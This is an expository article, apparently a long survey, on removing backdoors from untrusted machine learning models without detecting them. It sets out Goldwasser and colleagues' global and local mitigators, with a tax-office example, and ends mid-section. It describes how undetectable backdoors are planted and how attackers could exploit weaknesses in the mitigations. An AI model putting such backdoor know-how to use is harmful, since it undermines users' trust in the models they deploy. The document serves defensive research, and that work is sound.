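# Global and local backdoor mitigation: what each guarantees and what each costs

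## Backdoors and the idea of removing them without finding them

Backdoor mitigation means making a machine learning model safe to use when it comes from a party that the user has no particular reason to trust. A backdoored model is accurate on average, but on certain inputs it gives answers that an attacker chose. The attacker may well be the company that trained it. Many organisations lack the data, hardware and expertise to train models, so they buy them and depend on code and parameters that their own staff did not produce. For years one group of researchers hid backdoors while another built detectors, and neither gained a lasting advantage. In 2022 four computer scientists proved that no practical detector can find some backdoors. Some researchers have since tried instead to remove whatever backdoor a model may have without first establishing that it has one.

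### Average accuracy and the chosen input

A model, for this purpose, is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label. Inputs and their true labels come from a population distribution D, which nature fixes and the attacker cannot alter. The error rate of the model, usually called its loss, is the probability that it mislabels a random draw from D:

L(f) = Pr[f(x) ≠ y], where (x, y) is drawn from D.

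Average accuracy is one minus this number.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with a tax office. The US Internal Revenue Service buys a model from a company named Eve. The model reads a tax filing, together with the office's file on the taxpayer, and predicts whether the filing is fraudulent. A human auditor examines only the filings that the model flags. The model is right on 90% of filings drawn at random from the population, which the office considers excellent, but Eve has rigged some of its answers. Eve might keep a secret whitelist of favoured people whose filings the model always passes, and a blacklist of people whom it sends to audit. Or Eve might run a tax evasion service, in which every possible filing has some tiny edit, such as writing "133 E 64th St." for "133 East 64th Street", that changes the model's answer from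 "fraud" to "not fraud". Finding the right edit requires a secret key, which Eve holds and could charge taxpayers to use.

Goldwasser and colleagues draw a very broad definition of a backdoor from such cases. For a given population distribution and error rate ε₀, many different functions have a loss of at most ε₀, and a backdoor is any procedure that picks one of them adversarially. The definition requires no trigger or key, so it covers both the whitelist and the evasion service, and Goldwasser and colleagues maintain that it reasonably captures all current and future backdoor attacks. That is a large claim, but the definition excludes only models with poor average accuracy, which an ordinary test would expose, and attackers who can change the population distribution itself. A slightly odd consequence is that whether a model has a backdoor depends on how somebody chose it. An honest trainer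 could in principle deliver the same function, with the same mistakes, and it would not count as backdoored.

An accuracy of 90% gives the tax office no protection, because the backdoors affect too few filings to stand out among the model's ordinary errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 million filings arrive each year. The model is then wrong about 10 million of them, and a whitelist of 1,000 names accounts for at most one mistake in every 10,000. If the office checks the model on 10,000 random filings, the chance that they include anyone on the whitelist is roughly one in ten, and a wrong answer on that person's filing would look like any of the thousand or so other errors. The evasion service is even harder to notice, because filings with the secret edit hardly ever occur until Eve's customers submit them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser,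 Kim and colleagues, 2022) makes the same point about a bank that buys a loan classifier, where random spot checks confirm the accuracy but miss misbehaviour on rare inputs.

More generally, a model with a loss of ε₀ can still fail on every input in any set whose total probability is ε₀ or less. Accuracy is an average over randomly drawn inputs, but the tax office is worried about an input chosen by someone with a stake in the result.

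### Undetectable backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that in some cases searching harder for a backdoor cannot help. They call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm (one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem) can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. How strong this property is depends on the detector's access to the model. A black-box detector can only feed inputs to the model and read the outputs, while a white-box detector also sees its code and parameters.

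"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, against black-box detectors, an attacker can take any classifier and produce a backdoored version such that nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the two versions differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, and modern cryptography depends on them. The result against white-box detectors is narrower and covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks. For the Fourier networks, the proof assumes the hardness of lattice problems that also underlie post-quantum encryption. For the ReLU networks, it assumes the hardness of sparse PCA, the problem of spotting a faint pattern that touches only a few coordinates of noisy data. In both cases, a detector that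 can inspect every weight and all the training data still does hardly better than guessing.

These theorems show that undetectable backdoors exist, but not that a typical attacker plants one, so a detector may still catch a careless attacker. The white-box networks are also far simpler than those in use, as Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* stressed.

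Four papers from 2026 try to go beyond that limit. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that, for deep feedforward networks of a restricted design, no test can separate backdoored from honest models by more than a small margin, even with unlimited computing power and access to all the weights. The backdoor makes very different inputs give almost the same output. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof for pre-trained image classifiers under a sparse PCA assumption, but the clean model in its comparison is a copy with random noise added to its weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) criticises that choice as unnatural, though it only conjectures that its own backdoors in modern image networks are undetectable. *Implementing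 a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) adds no theorem, but it implements one of the 2022 constructions with ordinary numerical software and reports statistical tests that found no detectable difference from clean models.

### Removal without detection

If detection can fail in principle, a buyer has to assume that any model from an untrusted party may have a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues therefore called for ways to neutralise backdoors without detecting them, and examined some candidates. The buyer could demand a cryptographic proof that the provider ran the agreed training procedure. Producing this proof takes considerably more computation than the training itself, and the approach suits a provider who only rents out computing power, since a provider hired for expertise decides what the procedure should be.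 The buyer could instead train the model a little further and hope to disturb the backdoor. But the same researchers proved that an attacker can rewrite any neural network as one of similar size that computes the same function and does not change under further training by gradient descent, the standard method. They also analysed randomized smoothing, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input and protects only against edits to the input smaller than a size fixed in advance.

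The idea is to remove a backdoor, and be sure it is gone, even when nobody can find it. Or Zamir, who co-wrote the 2022 paper, gave the usual analogy in Quanta Magazine in 2023 when he said that people can use hand sanitizer without knowing that their hands are dirty. Goldwasser and colleagues use handwashing instead, which removes germs if there are any and does no harm if there are none. Similarly, the treatment has to leave a good model about as accurate as before.

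The defenses that Goldwasser and colleagues propose work only if the true labels approximately follow a function with a suitable mathematical structure. Their theorems cover linear functions, polynomials, and a class of functions on strings of bits. Nothing in the paper suggests that tax fraud fits any of these, so the tax office example illustrates the threat but not the defense. However, the structural assumption concerns the population distribution, which the attacker does not control. The only assumption about the suspect model is that it has good average accuracy, which the defender can measure.

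### The self-correcting calculator

The technique behind the cure is older than the problem. Goldwasser and colleagues introduce it with a faulty calculator, a program P that adds and subtracts modulo n, as on a clock face with n hours. P gives wrong answers on 15% of its inputs, and chance alone decides which ones. The user wants x + y and does not know whether this sum is among the faulty ones. Instead of asking for it directly, the user draws a random number u between 0 and n − 1 and calls P three times:

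1. ask P for x + u, and call the answer a;
2. ask P for y − u, and call the answer b;
3. ask P for a + b.

The random number cancels, so if all three calls to P return correct values, the result is x + y. With n = 100, x = 27, y = 58 and u = 64, the first call should return 91, the second 94 (which is −6 modulo 100), and the third 85, which is 27 + 58.

Each call goes wrong with probability 15%, so the probability that at least one of the three goes wrong is at most 15% + 15% + 15% = 45%, even if the failures are related. One trial is therefore less reliable than calling P directly, which would be right 85% of the time on a random sum. But P returns the same answer to 27 + 58 every time, right or wrong, while each trial with a fresh u is a new attempt that succeeds more often than it fails. So the user runs s trials and takes the majority answer.

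By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent trials, a 45% failure rate leaves the majority wrong with probability at most e^(−0.005s). That comes to about 0.7% after 1,000 trials and about one in 22,000 after 2,000. Progress is slow because 45% is close to a half. If P were wrong on only 5% of inputs, a trial would fail at most 15% of the time and some 20 trials would do as well as 1,000 do here. At no point does the user find out where the errors of P are. (The full statement in the paper has a further small term, which shrinks as n grows, for the chance that the random errors happen to crowd around the sum in question.)

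The calculator in its current form would not stop an attacker, who has no reason to scatter errors at random. An attacker who wants to spoil sums that begin with 27 can corrupt every addition whose first number is 27. With n = 100, this affects at most one input in a hundred, but the first call fails in every trial because it still contains 27. The defender needs a procedure in which each call, taken by itself, uses a completely random input.

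Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, describes one such procedure for a program that computes the remainder of x after division by a fixed number R. The corrector draws x₁ at random from a large range of whole numbers whose length is a multiple of R, and sets x₂ = x − x₁, wrapping around at the ends of the range. It runs the program on x₁ and x₂ and adds the two remainders itself, modulo R. For any x, x₁ and x₂ are each uniformly random, although together they determine x. If the program is wrong on at most a fifth of the range, a trial fails at most two fifths of the time, and a majority vote works as before. This holds whichever fifth an attacker corrupts, as long as the attacker chooses it before the corrector draws x₁. Letting the corrector do the final addition is a small change, but it matters because it removes the one call whose input would not have been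 random.

Both examples go back to the theory of program self-correction, in particular to *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems* (Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld, 1993; first presented in 1990). The paper deals with bugs, not sabotage. Proving a program correct is often harder than writing it, and testing can cover only a small fraction of the possible inputs. The paper therefore pairs a self-tester, which checks that a program is right on most random inputs, with a self-corrector, which uses that program to compute an answer that is almost certainly right for any given input. Both treat the program as a black box.

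Random self-reducibility makes correction possible. A function f has this property if f(x) is easy to compute from x and the values f(a₁), …, f(a_c), where the inputs a₁, …, a_c can be generated from x and each, taken alone, is distributed like a random input. According to Warmbrand, integer multiplication, modular exponentiation and matrix multiplication over finite fields all allow this kind of correction. The property lets us compute the value at a worst-case input from values at average inputs, where a backdoored model with good accuracy is reliable. Goldwasser and colleagues' main conceptual step was to connect this property with backdoors. The target function, which the true labels follow, must have the property, but the suspect model need not.

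### Queries, clean samples and what to ask for

A defender who tries this on a learned model can use queries and clean samples. A query is one evaluation of the suspect model on an input the defender chooses. A clean sample is an input drawn from the population distribution, together with its true label. The tax office makes a query when it enters a filing, real or invented, and reads the model's prediction. It obtains a clean sample when it picks a filing at random and has an auditor establish whether it was fraudulent. Queries are easy to make, but the attacker, Eve, may have corrupted any single answer. Clean samples do not depend on Eve, but each takes an auditor's time, and the defender cannot choose which filing is drawn. Running the model on a million random filings and storing its predictions as labels does not produce clean samples, because any backdoor Eve planted also affects those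 labels.

*Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, one of the 2024 authors, describes a defender with black-box access to the model and clean samples. The defence must be significantly more efficient than learning again from fresh samples. Otherwise the problem would be trivial, because a defender with enough clean samples could discard the suspect model and train another. Clean samples also let the defender confirm that the model is accurate enough for the method to apply, as the self-tester did for ordinary programs. Estimating the error rate takes on the order of 1/ε₀² samples, which the defender can collect before starting.

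A defender can use its queries and samples for either global or local mitigation. In global mitigation, the tax office produces a complete replacement for Eve's model, free of her influence, which it can install once and run on every later filing. In local mitigation, the office has a single filing x* and wants only the label that a clean model would give it, just as the user of the calculator wanted one sum rather than a repaired calculator. Local mitigation leaves the suspect model in service with its backdoor and must be repeated for each new filing, but handling one filing can take far less work than building a whole clean model.

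## What global and local mitigation each promise

Because nobody can inspect a cleaned model and confirm that an undetectable backdoor is gone, Goldwasser and colleagues define success by comparison with a clean reference model. Mitigation succeeds if its output is nearly the same as the reference, whichever suspect model it was given. Global and local mitigation both use this idea, but they produce different outputs, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove a different degree of closeness for each.

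### Inputs and outputs

Goldwasser and colleagues call the defender's procedure a mitigator. Every mitigator can query the suspect model f and draw clean samples from the population distribution D. It also receives the security parameter s and the input size n, which is the number of bits or numerical features in an input. It may use random numbers, and its running time must grow at most polynomially with n and s.

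A global mitigator outputs a function g that labels every possible input. A local mitigator also takes a particular input x* and outputs one label y* for it.

A defender can always use a global mitigator for local mitigation by building g and evaluating it at x*. A separate local procedure is therefore useful only if it uses fewer resources.

### The canonical model

The clean reference, called the canonical model, is generally a distribution over models, because honest training involves chance, for instance in which samples the trainer draws. It must have good average accuracy, and its definition must not depend on the suspect model. Goldwasser and colleagues give two examples in which nobody has singled out a taxpayer for special treatment. The canonical model could be the one the user would have obtained by training honestly in-house, or a uniformly random choice among all models with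 a loss of at most ε₁.

The formal definition of security is a chain of "for every" and "there exists", and its order matters. In words:

1. There is a failure bound μ(s) that is negligible, meaning that as s grows it eventually shrinks faster than 1/s, 1/s², or any other fixed power,
2. such that for every input size n and every population distribution D in some permitted family,
3. there is a canonical distribution of models,
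4. such that for every s and every suspect model f with a loss of at most ε₀,
5. the mitigator's output differs from the canonical distribution by at most μ(s), and its loss is below ε₁ except with probability at most μ(s).

The canonical distribution is fixed before the suspect model f, so the same reference must serve for every sufficiently accurate suspect model, honest or backdoored. If the reference could depend on f, a mitigator that returned Eve's model unchanged would pass, because Eve's model could be its own reference. With the reference fixed first, this mitigator fails, because two different suspect models cannot both match the same reference.

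A mitigator that ignores f and trains a new model from clean samples satisfies the formal definition perfectly, because its output does not depend on f. The definition omits the requirement that mitigation use far fewer resources than retraining.

The order also determines how much the attacker may know. Since f comes after everything except the mitigator's random choices, Eve can design her model with full knowledge of the population distribution, the canonical model, the algorithm and s. She must be ignorant only of the random numbers the mitigator will draw later.

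Alam and Saalmann express the same idea using a simulator, a standard tool in cryptography. The simulator is an imaginary procedure that has access to D but never to the suspect model. If the mitigator's answers are nearly the same as the simulator's, Eve can have had hardly any influence on them, because the simulator had no access to her work. The simulator only has to exist, so nobody needs to run it or know what the canonical model looks like.

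### Why the user should trust the output

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that a user should trust the mitigator's output if the user is willing to trust the canonical model and the measure of "nearly the same" captures everything the user cares about. They compare this with differential privacy, a method of publishing statistics about a group of people so that the result is essentially the same whether or not any one person contributes data. A person therefore need not worry about contributing. Similarly, the user need not worry whether Eve planted a backdoor, because the mitigator's output is essentially the same either way.

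The logic is sound, but the user has to judge whether to trust the canonical model. The formal definition requires this model to be accurate and independent of f, but does not require it to be benign. A canonical model could always pass filings from the mitigator developer's friends and still satisfy the definition, as long as the friends were few. So the user trusts the mitigator's developer instead of the model's vendor. This is probably an improvement, since a mitigator can be a short published algorithm, while a trained model consists of numbers that nobody can read.

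A canonical answer can also be wrong. If the canonical tax model misjudges 10% of filings, the cleaned model can be expected to misjudge about as many. The guarantee is that Eve has almost no influence over which filings are misjudged.

### Matching a whole model

Goldwasser and colleagues let the defender choose how to measure "nearly the same" to suit the application. The measure can be any rule that takes two distributions and returns a non-negative number. For global mitigation, they use total variation distance, which is very demanding.

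This distance compares the probabilities of events that concern the whole model, such as the model passing a certain filing or passing the filings of all 1,000 people on Eve's whitelist. If a canonical model would pass the entire whitelist with a probability of 0.1%, the cleaned model does so with a probability of at most 0.1% + μ(s). The same margin applies to any other pattern of answers across any number of filings. Nobody can tell the cleaned model from a canonical one with an advantage greater than μ(s), even with unlimited computing power and Eve's secret key.

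Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for bit-string inputs and approximately Fourier-heavy target functions. The guarantee does not bound the error on any single input. A canonical model is accurate on average but may be wrong about a particular filing, in which case the cleaned model is likely to be wrong too.

### Matching one answer to within a tolerance

The local theorems concern numerical predictions, and they use a looser measure. Goldwasser and colleagues call a local mitigator (ε, δ₀ → δ₁)-cutoff loss secure if it turns a suspect model that is usually accurate to within δ₀ into answers that are reliably within δ₁ of the canonical ones. More exactly, the suspect model may miss the true label by δ₀ or more on at most a fraction ε of random inputs. In return, writing g_ideal for the canonical model, which is here a single function:

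for every input x*, Pr[ |y* − g_ideal(x*)| ≥ δ₁ ] ≤ μ(s).

The answer must also be accurate. On a random draw from D, the probability that it differs from the true label by δ₁ or more is at most ε + μ(s).

The simplest local theorem covers target functions that are approximately linear. It allows ε up to 1/100, the tolerance grows from δ/(20n) to δ, and the failure probability is at most 4e^(−s). Suppose the tax office wanted to predict unpaid tax to within $100 from 100 numerical features. Eve's model would have to be within 5 cents of the true amount on at least 99% of filings, and a linear function would have to match the true amounts just as closely. No real tax system is that close to linear. If both conditions held, though, then with s = 20 the answer for any given filing would be within $100 of the canonical answer, except with probability about one in 120 million.

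The canonical model in this theorem, and in the similar one for polynomials, is the target function. The local theorems therefore bound the distance from the target function at every input, which the global theorem does not.

They are also weaker because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, the attacker can fully control where the answer falls inside the band. If the canonical answer is $5,000, Eve can move the prediction close to $4,900 for a favoured taxpayer and close to $5,100 for a disfavoured one. This is harmless unless something depends on differences of that size. If the office audits everyone whose predicted unpaid tax exceeds $5,000, Eve can decide who gets audited among the people whose canonical answers lie near that figure. Goldwasser and colleagues consider the looser measure entirely satisfactory in many applications. It probably is where the prediction is used as a quantity,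 but it is much less satisfactory where a threshold turns the prediction into a decision.

An optional third condition, unbiasedness, limits how Eve can steer the answers. A mitigator is unbiased if, for every x*, the average of y* over the mitigator's random choices exactly equals the canonical answer. Eve then cannot push a chosen person's answers up or down on average, but she may still make them more erratic. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for linear target functions when the noise in the true labels is benign, meaning independent of the input, symmetric about zero and rarely large.

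The failure bound in the proof of this unbiased version is much less useful, however. At the tolerance stated in the theorem, the bound is 4·exp(−(ln s)²/1152), which is negligible in the technical sense but drops below 1 only when s exceeds about 2 × 10¹⁷. For any realistic s at that tolerance, the proof therefore gives no meaningful limit on the probability of failure. The constants in such proofs are usually loose, and the mitigator may do far better in practice.

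### Hiding the attacker's influence by rounding

A defender who does not want the band can convert the local guarantee into a weak form of total variation security. The conversion uses what Goldwasser and colleagues call local TV, which is the largest total variation distance between the two models' answers at any single input.

The defender picks a number β and sets a step size α = β·δ₁. The new mitigator runs the original one to get an answer y, draws a random offset b between 0 and α, adds it to y, and rounds the sum down to a multiple of α. The canonical model changes in the same way, so its answers become random too. A small difference between two values of y then rarely affects the output, because it matters only when b puts a rounding boundary between them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the local TV distance is at most μ(s) + 1/β. The tolerance for accuracy grows from δ₁ to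 (1 + β)·δ₁.

With β = 20, the distance is about 5% and the tolerance is 21 times as wide. In the tax example, where δ₁ is $100, the step is $2,000. A canonical answer of $5,000 is rounded to $4,000 half the time and $6,000 the other half. If Eve pushes the unrounded answer to $5,100, the chance of $6,000 rises to 55%, and if she pushes it to $4,900, it falls to 45%. Her influence has shrunk to five percentage points, but an answer that was accurate to within $100 can now be off by as much as $2,100.

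The 1/β term does not depend on s, so extra computation cannot reduce it. The defender can reduce it only by accepting lower accuracy, and a distance of 1% would require a tolerance 101 times as wide. For global mitigation, by contrast, the whole distance is negligible in s.

This weakness comes from predicting real numbers, where small errors in the suspect model's answers carry over into the result, and not from cleaning one answer at a time. Alam and Saalmann describe a local procedure that recovers the true value with no error when the target function is a polynomial over a finite field, where arithmetic is exact.

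### Every input, one at a time

The bound for local mitigation holds for every input x* in the domain, including inputs that the attacker selects after designing f. The word "local" may suggest that the method protects fewer inputs than global mitigation does, and the abstract of the published version could reinforce that reading, since Goldwasser and colleagues write there that local mitigation works "with high probability for every input of interest". When one of Eve's customers submits a filing with the secret edit, the local mitigator returns an answer close to the canonical one for that edited filing, as it would for anyone else's filing.

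The guarantee applies only to inputs individually. For each input, the probability of a bad answer is at most μ(s), but this does not imply that all the answers are good at once with probability at least 1 − μ(s).

Alam and Saalmann use "local" and "global" in a different sense. In their lecture notes, they call randomized smoothing local because it relies on the model's behaviour at inputs near x*. They call the whole approach of Goldwasser and colleagues global because it exploits structure across the entire population distribution. In the accompanying slides, they use separate terms for the distinction that matters here: a defence is "offline" if it processes the full model in advance and "online" if it works at prediction time. Cleaning one answer for a polynomial target function is therefore "local" in the 2024 paper but "global" and "online" in the lecture.

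An attacker can defeat randomized smoothing by corrupting the whole neighbourhood of x*, while barely reducing the model's average accuracy. The local mitigators that Goldwasser and colleagues construct avoid this weakness because they query random points, as the self-corrector for remainders does.

### One fixed model or a fresh answer each time

Goldwasser and colleagues note that a global mitigator makes its random choices once and settles on a single deterministic function, while a local mitigator draws new random numbers, and new clean samples if it needs any, for each answer. They treat this difference as a technicality, which it is for the proofs, but it has several consequences for a tax office that has to run the system. These follow from the definitions, though the paper does not spell them out.

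One advantage of global mitigation is that the cleaned model gives the same filing the same label every time. A local mitigator may answer $4,920 on Monday and $5,080 on Tuesday, since each answer only has to be within $100 of the canonical $5,000. A taxpayer allowed to resubmit could do so until the answer fell below the audit threshold. Rounding makes this worse, because the two answers may become $4,000 and $6,000. The office could store its first answer to each filing, but a trivially altered filing would count as new.

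Alternatively, the office could draw the random numbers and clean samples once and reuse them for every filing. Goldwasser and colleagues mention this variant and say that all their results would be the same. The local mitigator would then also be a single deterministic function, so the office would get consistent answers. But the guarantee for each x* assumes that whoever chose x* did so without knowing the random numbers. If these never change, any filing that gets a bad answer will always get it, and an attacker who can submit many filings may find one.

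With a local mitigator, the risk of at least one failure can also grow with the number of filings. Over k filings, the probability that at least one answer falls outside its band is at most k·μ(s). For the linear theorem with s = 20, this bound reaches about 82% over a year's 100 million filings. A modest increase in s is enough to fix this, because the failure probability falls exponentially with s, and s = 34 brings the bound for the year below one in a million. A global mitigator's risk does not grow with the number of filings, because the cleaning happens once, when the model is built. But if the cleaning fails, every later answer comes from a model without a guarantee.

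The 5% that remains after rounding is harder to deal with because a larger s does not reduce it, and the distances for separate answers also add up. After 20 filings the bound reaches 100%, and the lemma no longer limits Eve's influence on the overall pattern of answers.

Finally, local mitigation keeps Eve's model in service, whereas the global mitigator that Goldwasser and colleagues construct outputs a function that no longer uses it, so the office can delete Eve's model. Keeping the model is safe only if it behaves as a function, meaning that its answer depends only on the current input. The definitions assume this, and a model that remembers earlier queries would violate it.

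In the self-correcting procedure for remainders, a program that sees only one of the two random numbers x₁ and x₂ gets no information about x, but a program that stores both can add them to recover x and check whether it is an input the program was built to spoil. The local mitigator for linear functions has the same weakness, because the points it queries in each trial lie on a line through x*, and the lines from two trials cross at x*. So the theorems do not apply if Eve hosts the model on her own servers and the office queries it over the internet. The office needs its own copy, with no memory between queries and no connection to Eve. Global mitigation needs the same precaution, but only during the cleaning.

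### What the defender can test and what it must assume

Both kinds of mitigation require the suspect model to have good average accuracy and the population distribution to belong to the family the mitigator was designed for, such as distributions whose labels are close to a linear function. Goldwasser and colleagues regard only the second condition as a security assumption, because the defender can check the model's accuracy on clean samples.

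The defender checks whether the model is right often enough on random inputs for the theorem to apply, and rejects the model if it isn't. This check cannot detect a backdoor, but the theorem covers every model that accurate, however maliciously Eve chose it.

The form of the population distribution is harder to establish. Goldwasser and colleagues treat it as prior knowledge, like the assumptions people often make when choosing a type of machine learning model. To test whether labels are close to a linear function, they cite a 2018 method by Kong and Valiant that works under certain conditions. They also suggest that, for some global mitigators, it might be possible to prove that high accuracy in the cleaned model g implies a suitable population distribution. The defender could then confirm the assumption afterwards by measuring g's accuracy.

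Without such a proof, accuracy is weak evidence that the guarantee holds. If the cleaned answers are much less accurate than the suspect model's, the defender knows that something is wrong. But good average accuracy doesn't show that the mitigation worked, because Eve's model already had it. A defender who is wrong about the population distribution may therefore get a plausible model or answer with no guarantee, and no warning that the guarantee is missing.

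## The case for cleaning the whole model once

A global mitigator gives the tax office an ordinary clean model, which the office can install, copy and keep using after it deletes Eve's. In the construction by Goldwasser and colleagues, the clean model is also an explicit formula, which a local mitigator does not provide. The formula is a sum of simple terms, each multiplied by a number. If the sum is short enough, a person can read it and see which parts of a filing affect the verdict. This partly addresses the worry that the user must trust the canonical model, because the office can then check whether the formula favours anybody.

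Unlike the looser local guarantee, total variation security also extends to anything the office computes from the clean model. The office could rank taxpayers, apply an audit threshold or merge the model with another, and none of these steps would give Eve more influence.

In return, the target function must have a particular structure, which Goldwasser and colleagues describe in terms of Fourier expansion.

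### Functions of bits as sums of parities

Suppose an input consists of n bits, each written as +1 or −1 instead of 1 or 0. For any set S of positions, the parity function χ_S multiplies the bits in those positions. For example, if S = {1, 3}, then χ_S(x) = x₁x₃, which is +1 if the two bits agree and −1 if they differ. If S is empty, χ_S is always 1.

As O'Donnell (2021) proves in the textbook *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, every function f from n bits to the real numbers has exactly one expression of the form

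f(x) = Σ f̂(S)·χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets S. The numbers f̂(S) are the Fourier coefficients of f. No term needs the same bit twice, because the square of +1 or −1 is 1.

The majority of three bits, which is +1 if at least two of them are +1, has the expansion

Maj(x₁, x₂, x₃) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If all three bits are +1, the sum is ½ + ½ + ½ − ½ = 1. If x₃ changes to −1, the sum is ½ + ½ − ½ + ½, which is still 1.

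To find a coefficient, multiply f by the parity function and average over all inputs:

f̂(S) = E[f(x)·χ_S(x)], with x uniformly random.

This works because the product of two different parity functions averages to zero, so every other term drops out. If f takes only the values +1 and −1, the coefficient measures how often f and χ_S agree. It equals 1 − 2·dist(f, χ_S), where dist is the fraction of inputs on which the two functions differ. A coefficient of ½ means they agree on 75% of inputs, and a coefficient of 0 means they agree on half.

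Goldwasser and colleagues also rely on Parseval's theorem, under which the squares of the coefficients add up to the average of f(x)². For a function with values ±1, that average is 1. The majority function's four coefficients, for example, each have a square of ¼. Because the total is fixed, only a few coefficients can be large. Two functions that are close on average also have nearly the same coefficients, by the same theorem applied to their difference.

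### Fourier-heavy functions

Goldwasser and colleagues call a function τ-heavy if each of its Fourier coefficients is either zero or at least τ in absolute value. For example, the majority of three bits is ½-heavy. By Parseval's theorem, a τ-heavy function with values ±1 has at most 1/τ² non-zero coefficients, however many bits the input has.

Juntas, which are functions that depend on only k of the n bits, are one family of examples. Any set that includes an irrelevant bit has a coefficient of zero. Each remaining coefficient is an average of 2^k numbers that are all +1 or −1, so it is a whole multiple of 2^(1−k). A junta on k bits is therefore 2^(1−k)-heavy for any n.

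Shallow decision trees are another example. A decision tree reads one bit at a time, and each answer determines which bit it reads next. The rule "return x₂ if x₁ is −1, and x₃ otherwise" is a tree of depth 2, because it never reads more than two bits. Its expansion is

½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂ + ½x₁x₃,

so it is ½-heavy even though the answer depends on three bits altogether. A tree of depth d is 2^(1−d)-heavy, and so is any ±1-valued function of degree d, meaning one whose expansion never multiplies more than d bits. The value of τ halves with every extra level, and a tree of depth 10 already has a τ of 1/512.

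### Listing the terms and measuring them

The global mitigator is Algorithm 1 in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper. It takes τ, the suspect model f and a batch of m clean samples (x₁, y₁), …, (x_m, y_m), where each xᵢ is now a whole input, and proceeds as follows:

1. Query f to obtain a list of sets that includes every S with |f̂(S)| ≥ 2τ/3 and no S with |f̂(S)| < τ/2.
2. For each S on the list, ignore f and estimate the coefficient from the clean samples, as the average of χ_S(xᵢ)·yᵢ.
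3. Output the function g(x) that adds up the listed parity functions, each multiplied by its estimated coefficient.

The first step uses the Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin published in a 1989 cryptography paper. According to *Finding Significant Fourier Coefficients* (2016), that paper did not describe the learning algorithm clearly. Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour later described it in terms of Fourier analysis, so it is also called the Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm.

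There are 2ⁿ coefficients, too many to check one by one, so the algorithm searches in groups. It starts with all the sets in one group and splits them into those that include position 1 and those that don't. It then splits each group by position 2, and so on. At every stage it estimates each group's weight, which is the sum of its squared coefficients, and discards any group whose weight is too small to contain a large coefficient. The weights of all the groups add up to at most 1, so only about 1/τ² groups can remain after each stage. After n stages, each remaining group contains a single set.

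It may seem that the algorithm would have to know the coefficients in order to add up their squares. Rothvoss (2025), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, lecture notes based on O'Donnell's book, proves an identity that avoids this. Suppose the search has reached position k, and the group consists of all the sets whose members among the first k positions are exactly S. To estimate its weight, the algorithm repeats the following trial and averages the results:

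- draw a random setting z for the last n − k bits;
- draw two independent random settings, y and y′, for the first k bits;
- query f at (y, z) and at (y′, z), and multiply the two answers by χ_S(y)·χ_S(y′).

The average of these products approaches the weight of the group. The two queries must share the same z. When many bits remain, two random filings rarely agree on all of them, so the search cannot run on clean samples alone. Each query on its own is still a uniformly random input, as in the self-correction of programs, so Eve can't tell from a single query what the defender is looking for.

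*A near-optimal Quadratic Goldreich-Levin algorithm* (2025) states a version whose query count is n log n times a polynomial in log(1/δ)/τ, where δ is the probability of failure.

A defender who could trust the answers to queries could use them to estimate the coefficients too, instead of using clean samples. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) recounts how Kushilevitz and Mansour learned decision trees this way, from queries to the true function, in time polynomial in the size of the tree. But the tax office can query only Eve's model, and Eve can nudge every coefficient of her model up or down a little. If the clean model copied those values, it would carry traces of her choices. Algorithm 1 therefore uses her model only to find which sets have large coefficients, and estimates those coefficients from clean data. It would be hard to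 use clean samples alone, because they suffice to estimate any given coefficient but do not reveal which of the 2ⁿ are worth estimating.

### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 6.3 in the paper concerns numerical labels between −1 and 1 and measures error by the squared loss, the average of (f(x) − y)². It makes these assumptions:

- the inputs are uniformly random strings of n bits;
- some τ-heavy function h predicts the labels with a squared loss of at most ε₀;
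- the suspect model f also has a squared loss of at most ε₀;
- ε₀ ≤ (τ/6)².

Then, for any target ε₁ greater than ε₀, Algorithm 1 is total variation secure, and its output has a squared loss of at most ε₁ except with negligible probability. The number of queries is polynomial in n, 1/τ and the security parameter s. The number of clean samples is

m = O((s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀))).

The input size n does not appear in this formula because the algorithm needs samples only to estimate the coefficients on the list. The list has at most 4/τ² entries, since each coefficient is at least τ/2 in size. To keep the extra loss below ε₁ − ε₀, the algorithm must estimate each coefficient to within ½τ√(ε₁ − ε₀), and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of that error bound.

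The labels may be noisy, with identical filings sometimes labeled fraudulent and sometimes not, as long as h still predicts them well. The first assumption is more restrictive, because real tax filings are nothing like uniformly random bits.

Corollary 6.5 adapts the theorem to classifiers, whose labels are +1 or −1 and whose loss is the fraction of wrong answers. The defender runs Algorithm 1 and then keeps only the sign of g(x). Taking the sign is one more computation on the cleaned model, so it cannot give Eve any influence. A wrong answer differs from the label by 2, so its squared loss is 4. The condition on ε₀ therefore tightens to (τ/12)², the guaranteed error rate must exceed 4ε₀, and the formula for m has ε₁ − 4ε₀ in place of ε₁ − ε₀. The proof thus does not rule out that cleaning raises the error rate of even a model with no backdoor from ε₀ to about 4ε₀.

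### Why the attacker cannot change the list

The method is secure because every sufficiently accurate model produces the same list. The proof uses only the triangle inequality and Parseval's theorem.

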